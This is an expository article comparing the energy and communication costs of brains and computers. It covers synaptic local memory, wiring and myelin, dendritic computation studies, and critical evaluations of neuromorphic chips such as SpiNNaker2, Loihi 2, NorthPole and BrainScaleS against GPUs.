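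The computer architect William Dally gave figures for modern chips in Communications of the ACM (2022). Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, or 0.02 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Fetching them from main memory, which is on separate chips, takes about 1.3 nanojoules (1,300 pJ), some 64,000 times as much. Almost all of this energy goes into the wires, and reading the memory cells takes very little. Distance matters even within a chip:

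| Operation | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit numbers | 0.02 pJ | 0.15 ns |
| Read both from a small 8-kilobyte memory | 0.64 pJ | 0.3 ns |
| Move both 1 mm | 1.9 pJ | 0.4 ns |
| Read both from a 256-megabyte memory on the chip | 58 pJ | 12.3 ns |
| Move both 40 mm, from corner to corner of a large chip | 77 pJ | 16 ns |

The ratio of 64,000 is misleading for ordinary processors. A general-purpose processor uses about 80 pJ to carry out an add instruction, 4,000 times the energy of the addition itself, because it also has to fetch, decode and schedule the instruction. Accessing main memory takes only about 15 times as much energy as the whole instruction. The full ratio applies to chips designed for one kind of work, such as AI accelerators, which leave out most of this overhead.

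Dally shows how much location matters with the example of 16 chips, each with 256 cores, adding up a large table. If each core adds the numbers in its own local memory and passes on only a subtotal, reading a number takes 1.9 pJ. If the program scatters the numbers and the work at random, reading one takes about 680 pJ, roughly 350 times as much. Recalculating a result can even take less energy than storing it. Writing a 16-bit result to off-chip memory and reading it back takes 640 pJ, while recalculating it in a network layer with 256 inputs takes about 41 pJ, for 256 multiply-and-add steps at 0.16 pJ each.

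Most computers have caches, small memories close to the processor that hold recently used numbers. A cache saves energy only if the program soon needs the same numbers again. A language model writing for a single user needs each of its weights, the stored connection strengths of an artificial network, once per word. If it uses 100 billion 16-bit weights, Dally's figures imply that fetching them takes about 32 joules per word and the arithmetic takes about 0.016 joules. AI chips reduce the energy used for fetching by keeping memory closer to the processor, and companies process many users' requests together so that each fetched weight serves all of them.

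### What a synapse does instead

A synapse stores the strength of a connection and applies it in the same place. The strength depends on physical features, such as how readily the axon releases transmitter and how many receptors the receiving cell has, so the brain doesn't have to look it up or move it.

If the brain had to fetch a 16-bit synaptic strength from distant memory for each of 10¹⁴ events at synapses every second, it would need about 32 kilowatts at Dally's rate, 1,600 times the power it runs on.

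Storing each connection's strength where it is used makes sense when the parts are slow. The average synapse is idle most of the time, but a multiplier on a chip can do a billion multiplications a second, so giving every weight its own multiplier would waste nearly all of that capacity. Designers instead share thousands of multipliers among billions of weights, which means moving the weights from memory to the multipliers. Computers therefore separate memory from processor partly because their arithmetic is fast.

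The brain's arrangement is also inflexible. A synapse can serve only the two cells it connects, and nobody can copy a person's synapses into another brain, whereas a computer can load a different program in seconds.

Silicon can combine storage and computation too. Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, describe a single transistor that stores a connection's strength, applies it and adjusts it. They estimate that analogue chips could eventually match the brain's energy efficiency, but only if most communication is local and signals are rare.

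The brain still uses a lot of energy to send spikes from place to place. Levy and Calvert, in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimate that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. By their accounting, communication uses most of the energy, as it does in computers. The ratio of 35 depends on what counts as computation. In Lennie's energy budget, more than half of a spike's energy goes to currents in the receiving neurons, which one could reasonably count as computation.

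### Short connections and a few long ones

A human cortical neuron makes about 17,500 synapses, so it can connect directly to at most one in a million of the cortex's other neurons. Most of its connections go to cells nearby. *Efficiency and Cost of Economical Brain Functional Networks* describes brains as small-world networks, which have dense local connections and relatively few long ones, but still have a short path between any two points.

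Paths between neurons can be short because each neuron has many connections. As a rough calculation, if each neuron connected to 10,000 others at random, a signal could reach 10⁸ neurons in two steps and 10¹² in three, more than the brain contains. Neighbouring neurons share many of their targets, so the actual number grows more slowly. But a few long connections offset much of this slowdown, and Krichmar, Severa and colleagues (2019) write in *Making BREAD* that any two neurons are only a few connections apart.

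A message can't necessarily follow a short path in the wiring diagram. Levy and Calvert calculated that a cortical neuron needs 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions to fire. A single spike will therefore rarely make the next cell fire, and a message needs many cells firing together at each step.

The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed in the 19th century that nervous systems save on wiring, and neuroscientists have suspected so since. According to the review *Network architectures supporting learnability*, there are about 40 million ways to arrange the clusters of neurons in a nematode, a tiny worm, and the real arrangement needs the least wire.

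The same review reports that the macaque brain's wiring looks designed more to reduce the number of processing steps than to reduce the length of connections. *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* describes an attempt to rebuild both animals' networks on a computer by balancing these two aims. The rebuilt networks had modules similar to the real ones. They also developed hubs, or unusually well-connected points, some of them in the same places as in the real networks. A long connection takes up space and energy, but it can save several steps of perhaps 10 milliseconds each.

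The brain also shortens its wiring by using all three dimensions. A flat square of 10¹¹ evenly spaced cells would be about 70 times as wide as a cube of the same cells at the same spacing. Chips have many layers of wire, but most have only one layer of transistors. The cortex is a sheet 2 to 4 millimetres thick, but folding brings distant parts of it closer together. Spread flat into a square, it would cover about 2,000 square centimetres and be three times as long as the brain. *The Wiring Economy Principle* cites a proposal that axons cause some of the folding by pulling strongly connected regions towards each other as the brain grows.

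### Fast axons take up space

The long connections run mostly through white matter, which makes up about half of the human brain. White matter gets its colour from myelin, a fatty wrapping that support cells put around axons. Myelin insulates the axon except at small gaps, and the spike in effect jumps from gap to gap. Few ions cross the membrane between the gaps, so the pumps do less work. This is one reason white matter uses less energy than grey matter.

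Thicker axons also carry spikes faster. Without myelin, speed grows only with the square root of the diameter, so an axon must be four times as thick, and take up 16 times the volume, to be twice as fast. With myelin, speed is roughly proportional to diameter, at about 6 metres per second for each micrometre, so doubling the speed takes about four times the volume. According to *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, people start to form myelin before birth and continue into late adolescence.

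Thick axons running among the cell bodies would push neighbouring neurons apart and lengthen the local connections. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, offer this kind of explanation for why gray and white matter are separate. Keeping the fast, long axons apart from the local circuits minimises the delays in both.

Large brains have disproportionately more white matter. *Beyond scaling* reports that across 59 mammal species, white matter volume grows as grey matter volume to the power 1.23. A brain with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter.

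These relationships make it very hard to speed up a brain by thickening its axons. Suppose every long axon became ten times as thick, and so carried signals ten times as fast. Each millimetre of axon would take up 100 times the volume, and the brain would have to grow to make room. A larger brain needs longer axons, which take up still more room. If white matter started as half of the brain and the volume of grey matter didn't change, the brain would end up about 7 times as wide, with about 350 times its original volume. Signals would travel ten times as fast over seven times the distance, so delays would fall by only about 30%.

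### Why faster neurons would gain little

Spikes travel at roughly 1 to 100 metres per second along most long axons, so they take 1.5 to 150 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Thin axons within the cortex are slower. In mice, *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* reports speeds of about 3 metres per second from the hand to the cortex and 0.14 metres per second between two neighbouring areas of cortex, including delays at synapses. In people, an electrical pulse to one part of the cortex usually produces the first response elsewhere within 50 milliseconds, according to *Intracranial Electrical Stimulation of the Superior Temporal Gyrus Evokes Rapid Responses*, which cites reports that more distant areas respond later.

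At 10 metres per second, a signal moves 10 nanometres in a nanosecond, less than the width of the gap at a synapse. A neuron that ran at 1 GHz would go through 15 million clock cycles in the time a spike takes to arrive from the other side of the brain.

Much smaller increases in speed would also be largely wasted. Take a neuron that responds in 5 milliseconds, Feldman's figure, and make it 1,000 times as fast without changing the axons:

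| Distance and speed | Travel time | Step now | Step with faster neurons | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm at 0.2 m/s | 0.5 ms | 5.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 11 times |
| 1 mm at 0.2 m/s | 5 ms | 10 ms | 5 ms | 2 times |
| 15 cm at 10 m/s | 15 ms | 20 ms | 15 ms | 1.3 times |
| 15 cm at 100 m/s | 1.5 ms | 6.5 ms | 1.5 ms | 4.3 times |

Only very small circuits would gain much from faster switching. The rest of the brain would also need faster axons, which take up a great deal of space.

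Chips have the same problem. By Dally's figures, a signal crosses a chip at about 2.5 million metres per second, far faster than a spike, but the crossing still takes as long as 100 additions. In the brain, a spike travelling 15 centimetres at 10 metres per second takes only three times as long as a neuron's response, so distant parts of the brain can work on the same computation with relatively little waiting. The brain has this advantage largely because its neurons are slow.

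### Computing in the branches

A neuron can also reduce communication by processing its inputs more before it sends a spike. The artificial neurons in most AI models multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and apply a simple function to the total. They have no shape, so an input's location doesn't matter. In a real neuron, inputs arrive all over a tree of dendrites, and neighbouring inputs can strengthen each other.

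Much of this depends on the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens fully only when glutamate is present and the local voltage is already raised. If several synapses close together on a branch receive spikes at about the same time, these channels can produce a response much larger than the sum of the separate inputs. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a simulated human pyramidal cell, the cortex's main type of excitatory neuron, could produce about 25 of these local responses independently, compared with 14 for a rat cell.

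In 2003, Poirazi and Mel compared such a cell to a network with two layers. Each branch processes its own inputs, and the cell body then combines the results, as *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains. Some human dendrites can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. Logicians call this operation exclusive or (XOR), and a unit that only adds weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't do it.

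Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to measure the complexity of a whole neuron in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They used a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with random spikes arriving at synapses all over the cell. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the same input, the cell's voltage and whether it would spike in each millisecond.

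In their 2020 preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues first tested a simpler textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires at a threshold. An artificial network with only one hidden unit could reproduce its behaviour. For the pyramidal cell, networks that connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next failed. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at successive moments, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Its score for predicting spikes was 0.991, which is the probability that it would rate a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a random millisecond without. The 2021 version reports that five to eight layers are needed. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, one hidden layer was enough.

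The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on the network's design, so this result doesn't by itself justify treating each neuron as a deep network and multiplying estimates of the brain's computing power accordingly. The convolutional network had 9.2 million adjustable parameters and was already close to its best performance with four layers, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched that network's accuracy on the same simulated cell with 53,000 parameters, and then with about 8,000 in a version that first added up neighbouring inputs on each branch.

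The smaller model needs so few parameters because it stores a memory of past input in 10 to 20 running values that fade over time, much as a neuron's voltage does. A convolutional network has to process a long stretch of past input again for every millisecond it predicts. The cell has 1,278 inputs, so the smaller model's 8,000 parameters come to about six per input, compared with more than 7,000 per input for the convolutional network. A cortical neuron is clearly more complicated than a weighted sum, but probably by a much smaller factor than the first study seemed to imply.

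### What a complicated neuron adds

A system can be hard to simulate even if it does little useful work. Exactly simulating the currents in one transistor takes thousands of arithmetic operations, although the transistor serves only as a switch. Likewise, some of a neuron's complexity may be a side effect of its biology, and predicting its response to random spikes doesn't show which parts of that complexity help the animal.

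A better test is to build networks from complicated units and see whether they perform better for the same number of parameters. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) reports such a test, using a version of the 2023 model. One task was to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. With the total number of parameters fixed, networks of many very simple units did badly, and so did networks of a few very complex ones. The best network had 512 units with 15 memory values each. With four times as many parameters, the best had 1,024 units with 25 each. These results suggest that moderately complicated neurons improve performance for a given number of parameters. The best memory sizes are also close to the 10 to 20 values that the imitation of the rat cell needed, though this may be a coincidence.

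Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, concluded instead that the benefit lies in sending out fewer numbers. In their model, each dendrite adds up its inputs and applies a simple function, and the neuron adds up the results and sends out a single number. A layer of 8 ordinary units with 8 inputs each has 64 weights. So does a layer of 4 neurons with 4 dendrites each and 4 inputs per dendrite. The second layer does the same amount of multiplication but sends out 4 numbers instead of 8. In general, if each neuron has K dendrites and the number of weights stays the same, the number of neurons is divided by √K.

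Wu and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers, using 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. With 4, 16 and 64 dendrites per neuron, the layers had half, a quarter and an eighth as many neurons as in the original. Accuracy stayed about the same down to a quarter of the neurons. The pattern was similar after they removed 85% of the connections, and in tests with other kinds of network.

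The dendrites therefore reduced the number of signals that one layer had to send to the next, much as Dally's cores save energy by passing on a subtotal. The dendrites didn't make the network better at learning for a given number of weights, although many researchers had expected them to. Poirazi, one of the paper's authors, had helped to develop the case for that expectation.

Dendrites also shorten the wiring. Each neuron has to reach √K times as many synapses, but the shortest branching wire through n points scattered over a flat surface grows only as √n. Because there are also fewer neurons to connect, the total length shrinks by a factor of the fourth root of K, so 16 dendrites per neuron halve it. Wu and colleagues' simulations of a flat chip closely matched this. In three dimensions the shortest wire grows as n to the power ⅔, and 16 dendrites cut the total by about 37%.

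These savings are less certain for a brain. Wu and colleagues didn't count the wiring inside biological dendrites, and their units send continuous values instead of spikes. They also worked with still images, while much of the complexity in Spieler and colleagues' units comes from memory over time. That difference may explain why Spieler and colleagues found better performance for the same number of parameters, while Wu and colleagues found only that less communication was needed. Neither result supports the idea that a neuron does as much useful work as a network with millions of parameters.

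### More neurons than a human

The number of neurons alone doesn't explain what the human brain can do. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) estimated that the brain of one adult male African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the usual human figure of 86 billion.

The elephant had 97.5% of its neurons in the cerebellum. Its cerebral cortex had more than twice the mass of a human one but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the study's figure of 16.3 billion for people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies in which individual human counts ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion, all above the elephant's count.

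The total also combines different kinds of cells. The cerebellum's tiny granule cells have only about four inputs each, while a pyramidal cell has thousands. An elephant has about 45 cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, compared with an average of about 4 in other mammals. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra cells may help control the trunk or process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate.

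Neurons are also sparser in the elephant's cortex, which has fewer than 4,000 per milligram of grey matter, compared with about 21,000 in the human cortex. At these densities, neighbouring neurons are about 1.8 times as far apart in the elephant, so a signal takes longer to reach the same number of cells unless the axons are faster.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex matters more than the total number in the brain. This argument is more specific but still relies on neuron counts, and comparing a single elephant with people can't separate the effect of cortical neurons from that of denser packing, different connections or language. The comparison does rule out the simplest argument, that more neurons in parallel always mean more intelligence.

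## What happens when engineers copy the brain's organisation

If the brain's organisation gives it an advantage, a machine with the same organisation should have some of that advantage. Engineers have built hardware modelled on the brain, called neuromorphic hardware, since the 1980s. Most of these chips copy only some of the brain's features, so comparing them gives an idea of how much each feature contributes.

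### Chips that send spikes

SpiNNaker2, a chip from universities in Dresden and Manchester, contains 152 small processors with 128 kilobytes of memory each. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) explains how it runs a network of spiking neurons. Each processor simulates a group of neurons, often about a thousand, and stores the strengths of their incoming synapses. Once every millisecond, a timer starts all the processors. For each spike that arrived during the previous millisecond, they find the neurons it affects and add the synaptic strengths to their inputs. Then they update every neuron's voltage. When a neuron's voltage crosses the threshold, its processor sends a short message containing the neuron's number, and routers copy the message to every processor that needs it.

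Intel's Loihi 2 works in a similar way. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip as having about 120 cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons. The cores send each other only non-zero values, and all finish one time step before any starts the next. A Loihi 2 message can carry a number, while a biological spike is always about the same size.

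Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has a large machine of each type. Intel supplied Hala Point, which uses Loihi 2 chips (Intel, 2024). Sandia's SpiNNaker2 machine has 24 boards of 48 chips, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*. A much bigger SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden has 35,000 chips, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). It can simulate 5 billion neurons in real time, according to NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025). The power figures for the two SpiNNaker2 machines are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by 1.25 watts, the power one chip draws with all its processors busy. They leave out cooling and other equipment.

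| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | up to 2,600 W |
| Sandia's SpiNNaker2 | 1,152 | 175 million | about 1,400 W |
| Dresden's SpiNNaker2 | 35,000 | 5 billion | about 44,000 W |
| Human brain | – | 86 billion | 20 W |

At full capacity, Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times faster than real time. At that speed, each second of simulated activity takes up to 500 times as much energy per neuron as a second of activity in the brain.

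Hala Point's neurons are also much simpler. It has 128 billion synapses, or about 111 per neuron, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in the brain. A SpiNNaker2 chip with 150,000 neurons has about 130 bytes of local memory for each neuron, which is enough for a similar number of synapses. Local memory takes up a lot of space on a chip, so a machine that stores every synaptic strength where it is used can't hold many. SpiNNaker2 can also use separate memory chips, though its software for spiking networks doesn't support them yet.

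The makers' efficiency claims need careful reading. Intel reported more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt on an ordinary neural network with 14,784 layers and random noise as input. Engineers had removed 90% of the network's connections, and only 10% of its neurons were active at a time, so the chips performed only about 1% of the possible multiplications. Intel also gives Hala Point a top speed of 20 quadrillion operations per second, but says that it can process 380 trillion synapses per second. The 20 quadrillion figure therefore appears to include multiplications that the chips skipped.

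Sandia Lab News describes SpiNNaker2 chips as 18 times more efficient than GPUs, a figure that also appears on the website of SpiNNcloud, which sells the chips. But when Scholze and colleagues ran ordinary neural networks on SpiNNaker2 with all the data on the chip, they measured 2.77 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. They list 2.68 trillion for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer for robots and cameras. SpiNNaker2's brain-like design gives it no clear advantage for dense arithmetic, though it may do better on networks with sparse activity.

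### When spikes should save energy

In an ordinary neural network, each connection needs one multiplication and one addition for every input. In a spiking network, all spikes are the same size, so a connection needs only an addition, and only when a spike arrives. Researchers disagree about how much energy this saves, largely because they count different things.

Suppose a neuron sends s spikes on average while the network processes one input, such as a photograph. Let M be the energy of a multiplication plus an addition, A the energy of an addition alone, and R the energy needed to read the connection's strength from memory. The spiking network uses less energy per connection if

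s × (A + R) < M + R.

Dally's figures for modern chips give M as about 0.16 picojoules (pJ) and A as about 0.02. The number of spikes at which the two networks break even then depends mainly on memory:

| What the comparison counts | Ordinary network, per connection | Spiking network, per spike | Break-even number of spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.16 pJ | 0.02 pJ | 8 |
| Arithmetic and a small local memory | 0.48 pJ | 0.34 pJ | 1.4 |
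| The same, if the ordinary chip uses each strength 8 times per reading | 0.20 pJ | 0.34 pJ | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic and a large on-chip memory | 29.2 pJ | 29.0 pJ | 1.0 |

If only arithmetic is counted, the spiking network has the advantage with up to eight spikes per neuron, but once memory is included, it has the advantage only if most neurons fire once or not at all. This limit is severe because a neuron that represents numbers by counting spikes needs up to 15 of them to send a number between 0 and 15. Loihi 2's messages avoid this problem by carrying the number itself, but the receiving core then has to multiply again.

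The formula also leaves out the energy needed to update voltages at every time step and to deliver messages, so it underestimates how much energy spiking networks use. It counts every multiplication in an ordinary network, but many artificial neurons output zero for a given input, and a chip can also skip multiplications by those zeros. Some networks pass on only the changes from one video frame or sound sample to the next. Zhou and colleagues expect this kind of sparsity to benefit ordinary networks more than spiking ones.

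Comparisons based on operation counts can favour either brain-like or ordinary chips. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* describes a chip modelled on the cerebellum that responds only to unexpected events. It detected irregular heartbeats with 98% accuracy in simulated tests and, according to the headline, needed 10,000 times fewer calculations. That doesn't mean it used 10,000 times less energy. *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) estimates from operation counts that one inference takes 0.6 microjoules on a GPU, compared with 0.82 and 22 on two neuromorphic chips, Intel's Loihi and SpiNNaker2.

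### What the measurements show

One of the clearest tests of event-driven hardware uses sparse coding, a method of rebuilding an image from as few standard patterns as possible. Units that represent similar patterns inhibit each other until only a few remain active. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke, 2026) compares one Loihi 2 chip with an RTX A6000, a powerful workstation GPU, on the same problems, each run for 1,000 steps. In the settings with reported figures, the GPU was 2 to 55 times faster, while Loihi 2 used 4 to 89 times less dynamic energy (the energy used above the hardware's idle level). Many of Loihi 2's reconstructions were somewhat worse, probably because it calculates with less precise numbers.

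Kasenbacher and colleagues also made the activity sparser by raising the threshold at which a unit becomes active. A tenfold increase cut Loihi 2's energy use by between 26% and 53%. The GPU's energy use changed by at most 15%, and in most cases it rose. This is good evidence that event-driven hardware can save energy when activity is sparse, in a way that an ordinary GPU program does not.

*Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) reports an even larger advantage. Its network detects faults in a machine from the sound, and Loihi 2 used 126 times less dynamic energy per sample than a Tesla V100S GPU, even including the energy for sending data to the chip. But dynamic energy excludes the power the board draws when idle. For a board with one Loihi 2 chip, that is about 1.8 watts, mostly for an ordinary processor that manages the chip. In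 one millisecond, the idle board uses about 40 times the dynamic energy of one sample.

Idle power matters most for slow tasks. Kasenbacher and colleagues' slowest run on Loihi 2 took 5.5 seconds and used 3.5 joules of dynamic energy, compared with 15.1 joules on the GPU. If their board also draws 1.8 watts when idle, the total rises to about 13 joules and most of the advantage disappears. In their most favourable setting, the run took 0.19 seconds, and Loihi 2 would still use about a fortieth of the GPU's energy.

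SpiNNaker2 shows the same effect. Scholze and colleagues used it to recognise hand gestures recorded by an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. At 300 megahertz, the chip used 1.02 joules to process one second of recording. At 150 megahertz and a lower voltage, it drew less power but took three times as long, so it used 2.01 joules. Running each processor fast only when many spikes arrived used the least energy, 0.74 joules.

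Part of the reason is that SpiNNaker2's idle processors still use a lot of power. At the lower voltage, busy processors use only 1.9 times as much as processors in standby. Under Levy and Baxter's rule, there is little reason to keep activity very sparse when the ratio is this low. Switching unused processors off completely raises the ratio to about 7, still far below Lennie's figure of more than 100 for strongly signalling neurons.

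Moving data in and out of a chip can also use more energy than the computation. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 simulated each step in 5 to 12 microseconds, while a GPU took 2.4 milliseconds. But communicating with the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as the ordinary processors used in total. *FeNN* (2025) describes a test that measured the whole system's energy use at the mains socket. A specialised spiking processor used about half as much energy as a Jetson's GPU to classify spoken digits. Most of the electricity in both systems went to the display and background tasks, but the ratio was still about a half after subtracting these.

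### The choice of baseline

GPUs work best when they process many inputs together, in a batch. A small network with one input leaves most of a GPU idle, and starting each round of calculation can take longer than the calculation itself. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) reports that larger batches cut a Jetson's energy per sample by a factor of up to 20. If batching helped the V100S as much in the machine-sound test, Loihi 2's advantage would fall from 126 times to about 6.

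Speed comparisons between chips also depend on the software. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports that Loihi 2 simulated a nematode's nervous system up to 1,211 times faster than a Jetson. The Jetson was running NEURON, a general program for detailed simulations, so the figure doesn't show how Loihi 2 would compare with a Jetson running a program written specially for its GPU.

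Defenders of neuromorphic chips reply that inputs often can't be batched. Intel points out that data from cameras arrives continuously, and collecting it into batches delays the result. A fault detector on a factory machine has only one sound to process at a time, so the right comparison is with a GPU processing one input at a time. This is true of such devices, but not of data centres, where thousands of people's requests arrive together.

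The energy use of Abreu and colleagues' language model depended heavily on how much work could be done in parallel. The model has 370 million parameters and a design that suits Loihi 2, with connection strengths that take only three values. On Nvidia's H100 GPU, it used about 9,800 millijoules per token when it generated text for one user. When it read a 16,000-token prompt, which the GPU can process in parallel, it used 0.9 millijoules per token, about 10,000 times less. Loihi 2 used 405 millijoules per token to generate text and 3.7 to read the prompt, so it needed much less energy than the H100 for the first task but more for the second.

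Abreu and colleagues mainly compared Loihi 2 with a Jetson running two standard language models of similar size. Loihi 2 generated text almost three times as fast with about half the energy, though these figures are estimates from a preliminary version. On six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 33%, the model for Loihi 2 averaged 39.6%, compared with 51.1% for Qwen, one of the standard models. Some of the energy saving may therefore come from using a weaker model.

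### Memory beside computation, without spikes

IBM's NorthPole chip, presented in 2023, copies the brain's local memory but leaves out the spikes. It has 256 cores, each with its own memory, and 224 megabytes of memory in total. The neural network has to fit in this memory, so the chip never fetches connection strengths from outside. IBM reported that NorthPole recognised 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, a GPU made with similar technology.

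Local memory probably explains only part of that gain. Scholze and colleagues list NorthPole at 200 trillion operations per second and 74 watts, or 2.70 trillion operations per second per watt. The V100 can do at most about 0.4 trillion per watt, partly because it uses more precise numbers. This difference in peak efficiency accounts for a factor of six or seven, which leaves a factor of about four for keeping the arithmetic circuits busy and moving less data. The design also limits model size, since a language model with 100 billion 8-bit weights would need more than 400 NorthPole chips just to store them.

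A chip from Peking University goes further and does the arithmetic inside the memory. It uses phase-change memristors, tiny cells of a material that conducts electricity well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. Each cell's conductance represents a number. Applying a voltage to a cell produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The memory therefore multiplies and adds without reading out the stored numbers, which is similar to how synapses work.

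The conductance of these cells drifts after programming, which is usually a nuisance. But the Peking team's chip, which solves equations for how a shape changes over time, uses controlled drift to adjust the size of each time step and keep errors small.

*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) reports that the chip was 50 to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. News reports quoted the top of this range. The paper combines hardware measurements with simulations. The task was to reconstruct the folded surface of a person's cortex, which the chip did in less than half a second, according to Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*. The advantage over the best specialised chips was smaller, about 4 to 36 times in speed and 12 to 25 times in power.

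Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) describes tests of how quickly the chip makes models of a brain, which don't establish the headline's claim that it is as fast as one. The tests do show that clock rate can matter little, since the chip runs at 50 megahertz, about a 28th of the A100's top clock speed, and is much faster at this task.

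### Brain-like circuits that run faster than brains

BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, copies the brain's spikes, parallelism and local synapses but runs much faster. Each neuron has its own analogue circuit, in which a real voltage rises and falls as it does across a cell membrane. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) report in *Constructive community race* that the version built on a whole silicon wafer runs 10,000 times faster than biology. At that speed, it can emulate almost three hours of neural activity in one second.

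A membrane's voltage takes roughly C/g to respond to input, where C is the membrane's capacitance and g its conductance. For a neuron this is often about 10 milliseconds. An electronic copy can be faster because engineers can choose a smaller capacitor and a relatively larger conductance, bringing the time down to a microsecond. A cell that would fire 10 times a second then fires 100,000 times a second. The circuit still does the same computation as long as all the delays shrink by the same factor.

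Signal delays limit how much faster than the brain a wafer can run. At 10,000 times biological speed, a spike that takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross the brain has to cross the wafer in 150 nanoseconds. By Dally's figures, a signal on a chip travels about 37 centimetres in that time, which is far enough. At a million times biological speed, it would travel less than 4 millimetres in the time available, too little to cross the wafer.

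The newer BrainScaleS-2 is slower, at about 1,000 times the speed of biology. It has 512 neurons on a chip, with small processors beside them that can change the synapses as the network learns. A day's worth of learning takes about a minute and a half. This speed is useful for learning experiments but less useful for controlling a robot, because the robot's arm doesn't move any faster.

BrainScaleS shows that a network can have spikes, local memory and massive parallelism without low firing rates. Its networks are small, though, so it doesn't show that anyone could build a whole brain this way.

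### Brains on ordinary computers

Researchers have also run brain-like networks on ordinary computers. Many groups have used the same model, which represents the circuit under one square millimetre of cortex, with on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. Senk and colleagues compared the groups' results. Some of the machines use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture.

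| Hardware | Speed relative to real time | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ordinary servers, 2018 | 0.4 | 9,941 nJ |
| First-generation SpiNNaker, 2019 | 1 | 601 nJ |
| Two newer servers, 2022 | 1.9 | 480 nJ |
| One RTX 4090 gaming GPU, 2023 | 3.7 | 74 nJ |
| 35 FPGAs, 2023 | 20 | 48 nJ |
| BrainScaleS wafer, smaller version of the model | 10,000 | 12 nJ |
| Living cortex | 1 | 0.00002–0.0008 nJ |

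A single gaming GPU used about an eighth as much energy as the first SpiNNaker machine, but its transistors came from a 5-nanometre process and SpiNNaker's from a 130-nanometre one, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Senk and colleagues calculate that SpiNNaker or the FPGAs would outperform recent processors and GPUs if they had equally small transistors. Brain-like organisation therefore does seem to help with this kind of work.

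Fast simulation depends on communication as much as arithmetic. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so at 100 times real time each step must finish in 1 microsecond. Sending a message between two servers takes half that time, even with a modern connection. One leading GPU program starts four separate calculations per step, at 2.5 microseconds each, which limits it to about 10 times real time.

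A network organised like the brain isn't automatically as efficient as the brain. Even BrainScaleS uses at least 15,000 times as much energy per synaptic event as the cortex. Some of this gap comes from materials and scale, and some from the overhead of making a general-purpose machine imitate neurons.

Much larger simulations are slower. In 2013, Japanese and German researchers used the K computer, then one of the world's fastest, to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. One second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. The computer drew about 12.7 megawatts at full load. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai later used 14,012 GPUs to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as in the human brain. The simulation had only about 550 synapses per neuron and ran at least 65 times slower than real time. At perhaps 300 watts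 each, the GPUs would draw about 4 megawatts.

The power needed also depends on how much biology the simulation includes. Chiel and colleagues cite a calculation based on a project to simulate a mouse brain in great detail. By that calculation, imitating a human brain would take far more energy than the United States produces in a year. Much of that detail may be irrelevant to thinking, as with simulations of single neurons.

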